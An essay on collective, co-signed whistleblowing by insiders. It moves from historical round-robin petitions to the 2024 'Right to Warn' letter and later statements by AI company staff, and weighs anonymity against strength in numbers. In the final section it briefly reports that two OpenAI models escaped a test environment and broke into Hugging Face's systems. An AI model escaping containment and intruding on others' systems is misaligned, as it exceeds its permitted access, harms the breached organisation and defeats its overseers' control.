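# Collective and co-signed disclosure as an alternative to individual anonymity

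## What it means to disclose together

A co-signed disclosure is one statement, complaint or letter that several insiders put forward together. They are usually current or former employees disclosing something about their employer that they think other people ought to know. It is an alternative to individual anonymity, in which one person reports alone and withholds their name.

Individual anonymity often fails because what a report reveals can identify its writer. Suppose an engineer writes anonymously to a newspaper about a failed safety test, and only six people saw the result. The employer can list six suspects without searching anyone's email. Those six are the eligible pool, meaning everyone who could have produced a given anonymous signature, judging by its label (such as "current employee of X") and by what the text shows its signers knew. Ten thousand people may fit the label, but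 the pool is still six because only six knew the result. If the employer guesses right, the engineer faces retaliation, which means dismissal, suspension, lost pay or equity, or other harm that an employer does to someone for speaking.

People can sign a group statement openly or anonymously. A named signer is one whose name the group publishes or the recipient knows. A verified anonymous signer's name is not published, but someone such as a journalist or lawyer has confirmed the signer's stated employer. A ring signature does something similar mathematically. It is a digital signature that proves one member of a listed group signed, without showing which one.

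### Two kinds of protection

A group may protect its members by hiding which of them spoke, or by making it damaging or pointless for an employer to punish those who did. Punishment damages the employer when it needs the signers. A company that dismisses two hundred engineers may have to stop work on a product, rather than just fill one post. Punishment is pointless when others would still support the claim after any one signer was gone.

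Extra signers affect these protections differently. Suppose twenty people could have written a statement. If one of them signs it anonymously, an employer with no other clue can put the chance that any given member of the pool signed at one in twenty. If five sign, the chance rises to one in four. In general, with *k* anonymous signers from a pool of *N*, the chance is *k*/*N*, so each new signature makes everyone in the pool more suspect, including colleagues who had nothing to do with the statement. When the signers are named, an extra name makes reprisals harder without making the other signers easier to identify, since the employer already knows who they are.

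Collective strength also conflicts with anonymity more directly, because a group that relies on its strength has to show itself. Colleagues cannot support a person whose name they do not know, and an employer cannot judge how much it would be harmed by losing people it cannot identify. Yet a signer who gives up anonymity to gain that strength cannot become anonymous again if too few others sign.

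### Forms of joint disclosure

The best-known form of collective disclosure is the open letter, which a group addresses to the public or publicly to a company. The June 2024 letter on a right to warn about advanced AI had both named and anonymous signers. An internal petition goes to management and stays inside the organisation, so the employer, who is best placed to retaliate, usually sees every name while nobody outside is watching. When a group complains jointly to a regulator, the agency knows who is complaining and may keep the names from the employer, though the questions it then asks can reveal how much its informants knew. In a joint court brief, people who are not parties to a lawsuit tell the judges what they know or think about it, and their names normally appear in the public record.

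United States labour law calls employees acting together over their working conditions "concerted activity". The term describes what the employees are doing and why, and it can apply to a petition or an open letter.

What a text contains matters more than where its signers send it. "This company should let its staff criticise it" is an opinion that anyone who works there can hold, so someone collecting signatures can ask people in any department. "This company released the product after it failed a test in May" discloses a non-public fact, and only people who knew about the test can vouch for it. Others may sign in support, but readers may easily mistake them for witnesses. Many letters mix opinion with disclosure. One telling detail in a page of general argument is enough to shrink the pool of eligible signers from the whole workforce to a project team. It may also put the signers in breach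 of a confidentiality agreement that the opinion alone would not have breached.

### The round-robin

By the early seventeenth century, sailors were sharing the blame for a complaint by signing it in a circle. In about 1627, seventy-six men wrote to a captain in Charles I's fleet that they would not weigh anchor until they had their pay and fresh provisions. They wrote the demand in twelve lines of verse and signed in a ring around it. The Wordorigins entry *round robin* (2023) reproduces the letter and cites a 1698 Admiralty court record that uses the name for such a paper, in a case about a crew who meant to take shore leave even if the captain refused it. It also quotes Charles Johnson's 1724 history of piracy, in which a company of pirates signed a petition in a circle so that the government could not single out anyone as "a principal Rogue among them".

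The seafarer Nathaniel Uring described the method in an account that Rediker quotes at length in *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. The men drew two circles on a large sheet, one well inside the other, and wrote their demand in the inner one. They signed between the two lines, starting at four points like those of a compass and then filling the gaps until no room remained. Nobody who found the paper could tell where the signing had begun. Uring thought the circle also held the men to their purpose. A sailor could not claim later that he had signed last and only after much persuasion, because the paper made them "all equally guilty".

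The round-robin's circle of signatures hid only the ringleader. A captain who seized it had every signer's name but not the order in which they signed. If anything protected the signers, it was his need for a crew to sail the ship. The circle spread the guilt along with the risk, because a reluctant latecomer could not excuse himself by pointing to his place near the end, as he could have on an ordinary list.

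Older reference works give the round robin a French origin. *Round Robin*, an entry in the 1895 revision of Brewer's dictionary of phrases, derives the name from *rond ruban*, a round ribbon, and credits the practice to government officers with grievances. *The last shot at "robin"* (2019), a post on Oxford University Press's etymology blog, rejects this derivation. It cites a military dictionary of 1802 for the story, in the form *ruban rond*, and calls the French phrase a "ghost word", which dictionaries copied from each other without evidence that anybody used it. The usage seems to have begun in the British navy. The origin of "robin" is unknown, though the post suggests that the petition may have been named after a kind of pancake, perhaps through sailors from Devon. The custom lasted well into the age of steam. The National Maritime Museum's *Round Robin petition signed by 16 members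 of the crew* of the *Vallore* is a complaint against their captain from November 1881.

Crews in the Royal Navy also wrote letters that bore no individual names. Neale (1990), in *Forecastle and Quarterdeck*, a study of naval protest between 1793 and 1814, describes letters signed "Eurydice Ship's Company" or "Winchelseas". These signatures covered everybody aboard, and the polite wording carried an unspoken threat that an organised crew might make trouble. In September 1793 the Winchelseas told their admiral that they would never go to sea under Captain Fisher. The next morning forty-four of them barricaded themselves below decks and stood in the dark with their backs to Fisher so that he could not see their faces. At the court martial every witness from the lower deck swore that he had recognised none of his shipmates. The court still had two seamen flogged, one with 131 lashes and the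 other with 141. Nine days later Fisher left the ship, as the crew had wanted.

Japan had its own circular form, the *karakasa-renban*, or umbrella signature, and historians disagree about its purpose. Oda (2022), in *一揆とコミュニタス・無縁・コモン*, an anthropological essay on medieval leagues, follows the historian Katsumata in tracing it to pacts between local lords. The order of signatures normally showed rank, so lords who wanted to meet as equals signed in a ring or wrote "in no particular order" before their names. These lords had no ringleader to hide, but scholars have usually explained the later peasant versions as a way to conceal one. Oda thinks equality was the more likely motive there too. A circle could serve both purposes, and peasants certainly had reason to conceal their leaders. After a tax protest in 1686, the authorities restored the old rate and executed the leaders and members of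 their families, according to the Azumino education board's lecture notes *貞享騒動とその時代* (2017).

In the essay, Oda also describes how monks in medieval temple assemblies wrapped their heads in their robes and disguised their voices. The historian Goza sees this simply as anonymity, which let each man speak his mind. Oda doubts it, since monks who lived in the same temple would surely have recognized each other anyway.

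A village dispute of 1826 suggests that numbers can protect signers even after their names are known. The smallholders of Imaichi, in what is now Fukui prefecture, signed a circular pledge to press their demands jointly. When domain officials learned of it, the smallholders' representative, Mozaemon, burned it. The senior headman, Kataoka Gorobei, then summoned him for questioning and made him reconstruct it, which is why the surviving copy has every name in one handwriting and no seals. Kataoka now had the names, but he punished nobody. He asked the domain to take no action and had the rents reduced, as the smallholders wanted. *傘連判状（越前の村方騒動）*, a guide for schools from the Fukui Prefectural Archives, suggests that he feared punishment would set off another disturbance. Kataoka was also unusually accommodating. He sided with smallholders so often that the headmen of the twenty-three villages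 under him eventually petitioned to leave his district. A harsher official with the same list might have acted differently.

Listing signatories alphabetically now serves the same purpose as signing in a circle, because the order of names doesn't show who started the letter or who hesitated. The protection is weaker than it was on paper, however, because a shared electronic document may record who created it and when each person added a name.

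### Going first and gathering names

The first person to speak bears the most risk, so people who would join a group may all wait, which is known as the first-mover problem. Fifty employees might each be willing to sign a letter that already had forty-nine names on it, but the letter may still never exist because none of them is willing to be the only name on it for a day. Management may then take the silence for contentment. Rediker records that seamen used the round-robin partly "to try ye Strength of their party", or count their supporters before they acted. But the circle hid the order of signing only from the captain, and somebody still had to sign an empty sheet in front of his shipmates. An information escrow addresses the problem of going first. A third party or a program holds a report and releases it only when a set condition is met, usually the arrival of a matching report.

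An employer may single out the organisers, who draft the text, recruit signers or collect signatures. Even a company that could not manage without two hundred signers could replace the two who brought them together, and dismissing those two may frighten the rest. Listing everyone equally does little to protect organisers, because organising leaves traces. In the navy, handwriting could identify them. When marines on the *Bellerophon* complained in 1795 of having to do seamen's work, somebody recognised the hand of John Cook, a former attorney, who then gave evidence against nine of his comrades. The court convicted all nine but let them off with a warning to write no more letters. On the *Eurydice* a year later, the first lieutenant threatened to stop every indulgence until he found the writer of a letter, and several of the crew seem to have named Bryant McDonough. His shipmates saved him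 at the trial. Several witnesses said they could remember nothing, another thought the writing belonged to a man who had already deserted, and the court acquitted McDonough. Neale finds only one or two such trials a year in the whole navy, against an enormous number of letters, so the risk from any one letter was small, though it fell mainly on the writer.

There are four competing views on whether and how insiders should disclose together. The first is that they should sign by name and in large numbers, because an employer cannot easily punish hundreds of people it needs. The second is that they should sign anonymously after someone has verified their employment, so that readers can trust that the signers are employees without learning their names. The third is to hold each report until someone else makes the same one, so that nobody has to go first. The fourth is that insiders should not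 co-sign when few people could have signed, because each added signature then helps the employer work out who the other signers are.

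## The June 2024 letter on a right to warn about advanced AI

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak about the technology's risks. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Most of the thirteen came from OpenAI, which had just apologised for an agreement that kept its former employees quiet.

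### OpenAI's leaving agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in company equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. It asked employees who resigned to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising OpenAI for life and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the ban extended to criticism based on publicly known facts.

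The secrecy clause made the first-mover problem worse, because nobody who had signed the agreement could safely tell a former colleague about it. It came to light through Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he confirmed on the online forum LessWrong that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that helps AI insiders find legal advice, credits his public statements with starting the conversations that brought the letter's signers together. He still could not say everything, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined the company continued to apply.

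Piper's report appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Within days Vox published leaked documents, and Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the leaving papers. It also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard leaving papers and to release former staff from it unless the ban had been mutual, according to a CNBC report carried on NBC Los Angeles.

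OpenAI had therefore conceded the main grievance twelve days before the open letter came out, and Kokotajlo and the press deserve the credit. Some former employees still had doubts, which the blogger thezvi collected in *OpenAI #8*. In some emails OpenAI released people from the ban on criticism, while in others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the ban. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that his email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning that he had agreed to it. He kept quiet until the company gave him permission. Former staff also still depended on OpenAI to turn their equity into money. In at least two sales that the company organised, they could sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees, and OpenAI's documents let it buy out former staff at "fair market value" whenever it chose.

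### Who signed

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists its named signers alphabetically, followed by the anonymous ones. Each entry gives the signer's employer and whether the signer still worked there.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
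| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The letter combined named former employees with four anonymous signers marked "currently OpenAI". Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the current employees had stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Readers could check who the named former employees were, and those signers could give interviews and answer questions. The current employees' signatures were evidence that people still at the company shared the concern, which made the letter harder to dismiss as the work of people with a grudge or out-of-date knowledge. Tolga Bilge, whom thezvi quotes, called it remarkable that four had signed at all, though thezvi also pointed out that they were a small share of the staff.

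The letter's two publicly known organisers, Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, had also left OpenAI, so the company could not discipline them as employees. Ziegler, an engineer who left in 2021, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that he had not feared speaking out internally while he worked there. He was lending his name to a worry that other people had. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story, represented the group without charge. Little else is public about how the group formed.

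Readers had to trust the named signers about the anonymous entries. The signers did not say who, if anyone, had checked that the six unnamed people worked where the list placed them, and readers had no independent check to consult. A false entry would have damaged the reputations of Kokotajlo and the other named signers, which gives some assurance that the list was accurate.

Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, and the letter does not explain why. Former staff in general still held equity that they needed OpenAI's permission to sell, and some may have doubted that the company had fully released them. They could also have been concerned about how new employers would react.

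Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer who still worked for the company listed beside his name. He said he had no particular warning about his current or former employers and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He wanted to show that the letter was about all the leading AI companies, not just OpenAI. He may have been able to sign by name because Google DeepMind was a safer place to do so, or because he was not accusing it of anything, but one signature is not enough to tell which mattered more. He had previously worked at Anthropic, another AI developer, which is presumably why Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers* includes Anthropic among the signers' employers.

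### The four commitments

The signers asked companies to make four commitments. First, a company would not make or enforce agreements that banned criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested equity. Second, it would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it would support a culture of open criticism in which staff could also speak to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

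The letter does not define "verifiably anonymous". The natural reading is that employees should be able to confirm that the channel hides their identity without taking the company's word for it. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", which AIWI dates to April 2024. A hotline may hide the caller from managers, but the signers also wanted reports to reach people outside the company. Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI signers, explained that an employee who discovered the company had broken one of its own safety commitments might have nobody to tell except the company, since breaking a voluntary promise is usually not a crime and confidentiality agreements prevented the employee from going public.

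The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wrote, current and former employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company that wanted to avoid public disclosures could therefore make them less likely by building the channel.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist, but said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets on their own judgement, and that some secrets of leading AI companies were dangerous to reveal. He also thought the demand would damage the signers' cause. AI companies had let their staff voice fears of catastrophe publicly as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers reserved a right to break that rule,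 he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic drew on her own experience to answer the worry about being left out of meetings. She said colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of product launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But opposing a launch inside the company is different from publishing its secrets afterwards. Saunders and Ziegler replied more directly that the purpose was to get companies to create a reporting procedure that people would use. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI would probably not create one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

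The commitment was narrower than "carte blanche" implies. It covered only risk-related information disclosed after other processes had failed, and it asked people to avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily. But the signers did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. In practice that would often be the employee who wanted to speak, so Achiam's objection has some force. Thezvi supported the other three commitments but thought this one went too far, partly because he did not believe any company would keep it. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, though he thought a company should at least not sue or blacklist them.

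Achiam's picture of open debate also became harder to maintain. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, a small policy group, accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. Achiam, by then the company's head of mission alignment, responded in a personal capacity and began by calling his post "possibly a risk to my whole career", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Asking for a right without using it

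The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight and have to share little of what they know with governments. They asked for a right to disclose confidential information but disclosed none in the letter, which contains no test results, internal decisions or accounts of incidents at any company.

The letter kept to opinion, which lowered the risk to everyone who signed. OpenAI had little ground to claim that they had broken their confidentiality agreements, and the content did not narrow the pool of people who could have signed. For the four entries marked "currently OpenAI", that pool was the whole workforce, and for the two former employees it was everyone who had left. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the leaving agreements, and two signers from a pool of that size would be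 one person in 250.

Some readers found the letter empty. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized "opaque open letters" that contained little about what safe development would look like in practice. It also gave the most likely explanation, that confidentiality agreements forbade the signers to say more. The letter was protesting against those agreements, among other things, so its vagueness was partly an example of the problem.

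Former employees made the specific accusations separately, under their own names. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Making the claim in an interview instead of the letter avoided implying that the anonymous signers knew about it.

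In a letter to Altman, US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) quoted the signers as having announced in the open letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That phrase does not appear in the open letter. It comes from the email in which Kokotajlo told his team that he was resigning. The two legislators therefore credited the anonymous employees with a much harsher judgement of their employer than the one they had signed. Anyone who co-signs with an outspoken organiser runs this risk, and an anonymous signer can hardly come forward to correct the record.

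### Replies and doubts

OpenAI answered politely and in general terms. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company pointed to the hotline and to a new safety committee of board members and company leaders, which The Decoder noted included Altman himself. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that it also cited question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. These were all internal channels, and employees who attended a meeting would be visible to the people they were criticising. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether it accepted the four commitments. Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Washington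 Post.

Other doubts were about open letters in general. By June 2024 there had been many about AI, including calls for a treaty and for respect for copyright. Andrew Brodsky, who studies workplace communication at the University of Texas, said in Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* that readers have limited attention and many letters get lost. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whose own dismissal by Google had prompted an open letter in 2021, admitted to fatigue with open letters and had declined to sign some that she agreed with. But she found this one unusually direct about the accountability of AI companies, whereas large coalitions often produce vague wording because their members disagree. Her view is compatible with Newton's, because the letter made specific demands without giving the evidence for them.

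Hilton argued for the letter on the grounds that the public had no good way to tell whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises. Employees could inform the public, but only if they could speak without being punished. After reading OpenAI's reply, Ziegler similarly told CNN that outsiders could not easily judge how seriously the company took its safety testing, especially when it was under commercial pressure to move quickly. On this view, the letter did not need to reveal anything itself, because it was asking for conditions that would allow later disclosures.

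Some of the changes the signers wanted followed, though the leaving-agreement scandal makes it hard to say how much the letter contributed. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which it said it had long had. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies. AIWI's preliminary review found that the protections might be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the people handling complaints were not clearly separate from executives and the legal department. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements. One of its co-founders dated the change to 1 June 2024, three days before the letter.

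Other companies changed their policies less. The January 2026 edition of an index of AI companies' safety practices gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. The clearest sign of the letter's influence is in lawmaking. California's governor convened experts to advise on AI policy, and their report referred to the signers' demands. A later state law with whistleblower protections built on the report's recommendations.

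### Later disclosures by former staff

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning the authorities. Five senators then wrote to Altman about the agreements. The commission has not publicly disclosed any action.

That August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) asked California's leaders to pass SB 1047, a large-model safety bill that OpenAI opposed. The only signatories were these two former employees, who both gave their names and included much of what the June letter had left out. They wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, that it had suffered a major security breach despite claiming strict controls, and that it had dismissed a colleague partly for raising security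 concerns. The source for the dismissal was an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher. He has said the company told him that a security memo he had shared with the board was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information.

Saunders also testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) describes long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who used it, and he attached the June letter as an appendix. He had left OpenAI seven months earlier and was already publicly known as a critic, so testifying did not risk his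 job there or his anonymity.

Former employees acted as a group again in April 2025, when OpenAI planned a restructuring that would free its business from the control of its founding nonprofit. Elon Musk, an early backer, was already suing the company, accusing it of betraying its original mission. On 11 April, twelve former employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting the argument that OpenAI was abandoning that mission. Lessig filed the brief for them. In an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then at Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees (Fortune, 2025).

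Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined more than twenty outside experts in an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". Five of the nine, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, had also joined the court brief. The signers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed, to halt the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that the change would breach the nonprofit's duty to the public and strip the two officials of their power to protect it. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would grow stronger, and said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor with a similar structure. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), the group pointed out that none of the signers did. Named signers invite this kind of reply because a company can discuss their careers instead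 of their argument, but they can also correct it the same day.

### What happened to the thirteen

There is no public record of a company retaliating against any of the thirteen signers over the letter, and none of the six anonymous signers has come forward. AIWI follows the named signers' careers in some detail and reports no retaliation.

Most of the letter's named signatories still work in or around AI. Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Ziegler and Saunders both work at Anthropic, so at least one leading AI company was willing to hire people who had publicly criticised another. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and Hilton the Alignment Research Center, both outside the large companies. Ramana Kumar leads an open-source software project, and Carroll Wainwright has not named the organisation he works for. Nanda and Ziegler also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026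 statement in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted under the same title also includes Achiam, who had criticised the 2024 letter and was still at OpenAI.

This is good news for the named signers but weak evidence that signing was safe. Six of the seven had already left the employer listed beside their name, so it could not dismiss them. Nanda could have lost his job and did not, but he had not criticised his employer. Retaliation can also be too slight to leave a record. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who now evaluates AI models at the research organisation METR, has described companies becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

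Even less is publicly known about the four anonymous signers who still worked at OpenAI. Many people left the company that summer. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of highly capable AI remained by August, though he thought those who left were "sort of individually giving up" rather than leaving together. Nobody has publicly connected any of these departures with the anonymous signatures. If OpenAI had identified and punished one of the four, that person would have had to give up their anonymity to say so.

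## The case for signing by name in large numbers

People who favour signing by name point out that a leading AI company depends on researchers who are very hard to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* puts the value of a good one at tens of millions of dollars, and argues that AI companies are already averse to firing dozens of them at once, particularly as the attempt would probably make national news. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says companies also fear that their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would gradually make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

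Names also make a statement easier to believe, because readers can check who signed and know that signers lose some reputation if they turn out to be wrong. Anonymous signers take no risk that readers can see. A public list also shows employees who else agrees, which may matter most to those who want to speak but think they are alone.

### How numbers change the risk

Suppose an employer will dismiss at most five signers and picks them at random. Each of *n* signers then has a 5/*n* chance of losing their job. With thirteen signers, as on the June 2024 letter, that chance is 38%. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company staff, had 1,134 signers on its first day, so the chance would be about 0.4%.

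The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases. Extra names lower each signatory's risk, but they reduce the total harm only if they deter the employer from dismissing anyone. The 0.4% is also too low, because the 1,134 signatories worked for nearly a dozen companies, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and each company can dismiss only its own staff. The table applies the same rule to the four largest groups, using the counts in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day.

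| Employer | Signers | Chance for each if the employer dismissed five at random |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 1.5% |
| Google | 191 | 2.6% |
| Meta | 62 | 8.1% |

These counts include anonymous signers. An employer would have to identify them before it could dismiss them, so each named signer would face a somewhat higher risk. A few small firms had only one signer, who had no colleagues to share the risk with.

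However, employers have no reason to choose whom to dismiss at random. Suppose two people organise a letter with 1,000 signers, and the company dismisses both of them and three others at random. The organisers are certain to lose their jobs, while everyone else has a 0.3% chance of losing theirs. Another thousand signatures would halve that chance but wouldn't help the organisers. Large numbers therefore give the most protection to people who join late and have little to do with the letter.

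A company might also punish the signers it can most easily replace. The *Pacing the Frontier* list includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer as well as researchers. The researchers' scarcity protects these colleagues only if the company expects researchers to object when it dismisses a recruiter. The limit of five applies only to punishments that also hurt the employer. A company could pass three hundred people over for promotion or leave them out of meetings with little harm to itself.

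### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why a group may fail to act even when nearly everyone in it is willing. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

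His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others to act first. Although the two crowds differ by only one point in one person's threshold, an observer would describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a vandal.

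Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation rises past about 12.2, the number of people who act jumps from about six to almost everyone. The average threshold is still 25, but slightly more people have low thresholds, and they bring in the rest.

The same reasoning applies to letters. If one employee complains and nobody joins, management cannot infer that the others are content, because one more person willing to go second might have brought in the whole staff. An organiser should therefore look first for people with low thresholds. These are often people whom the employer has little power to hurt, such as the former employees who filled this role in June 2024.

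Senior signers can help too. Granovetter allowed for people being influenced more by friends than by strangers, and an employee who would ignore ten unfamiliar names may well follow their own chief scientist. Organisers can also gather signatures privately and publish them together, so that nobody outside the group sees a list with one name on it and only the people collecting signatures need to know who signed first. Metz and Ghaffary note that Bloomberg had reported staff circulating *Pacing the Frontier* before its release, so it was not completely secret, but it still appeared with more than a thousand signers.

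### Common knowledge

People in Granovetter's model can see how many others have acted, but people in an office often have to guess what their colleagues would do. Their guess depends partly on what they think those colleagues are guessing about them.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing it. Suppose two engineers would each sign a letter if they were sure that the other would. A friend tells each of them, separately, that the other is willing, but neither knows what the friend told the other. The first engineer reasons that her colleague will sign only if he expects her to, and as far as she knows, he has no idea that she is willing. He reasons the same way about her, and both wait. If the friend had told them together, each would have known what the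 other had heard, and both could have signed.

A confidential staff survey can leave employees unable to count on each other, even if most of them share a worry and some suspect they are in the majority. A public list of names removes that doubt, because each person who reads it knows that the others can read it too.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" (quoted in Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, made the same point in a comment that akrolsmir reproduces, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that everyone else also wants to slow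 down.

Schulman and Klingner were thinking about how rival companies and countries could slow down together, but a list that helps with that also helps protect the people who sign it. An employee of Meta who reads dozens of colleagues' names on it learns whom to talk to and that they have already accepted some risk.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most successful letter AI company staff have signed was about who should run their company. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter to the board, and soon about 700 of the 770 staff had.

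The signers demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new independent directors and then resign. They warned that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to lead, where Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, although he sat on the board and had helped dismiss Altman. Late on the Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept his seat.

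No employer can carry on after losing nine in ten of its staff, so the threat was about as strong as employees can make. It was also unusually safe to make, because the signers were siding with most of the company's senior managers against a small board and had another employer waiting for them. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their success shows how much power a nearly unanimous staff has, but it is little evidence of how a company would treat people who signed against its management.

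The letter's completeness created a different risk, because a list of nine in ten employees also reveals who is missing. Only about 70 people had not signed, and anyone with a staff directory could work out who they were. Outsiders could make narrower comparisons without a directory. One person compared the list with an OpenAI research paper's ten authors and found that five had signed, well below the company's average, although one of the other five had already left and could not have signed. Such comparisons can easily be unfair. An employee may not have signed because of illness, a visa or a dislike of petitions, and an earlier copy of the list makes someone who signed late look like a refuser.

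Accounts differ on how freely people signed. That December, Business Insider reported that long-serving employees had drafted the letter and called colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, and that some staff had felt pressure. An OpenAI employee posting as "roon" disputed this, saying that half the company had signed between two and three in the morning and that peer pressure could not have achieved that. Both accounts could be true. Granovetter's model predicts a sudden rush once enough people have joined, and the rush would look the same whether the latecomers agreed with the letter or just did not want to be missing from it.

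Non-signers stand out only when nearly everyone signs. In July 2026, about twenty-nine in thirty OpenAI employees did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, so not signing revealed almost nothing about a person. A named letter is probably safest for everyone when it has enough signers to protect each other but too few for silence to count as dissent.

### Pacing the Frontier

The statement, only a few sentences long, appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The signers wrote that the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together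 do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the statement's website.

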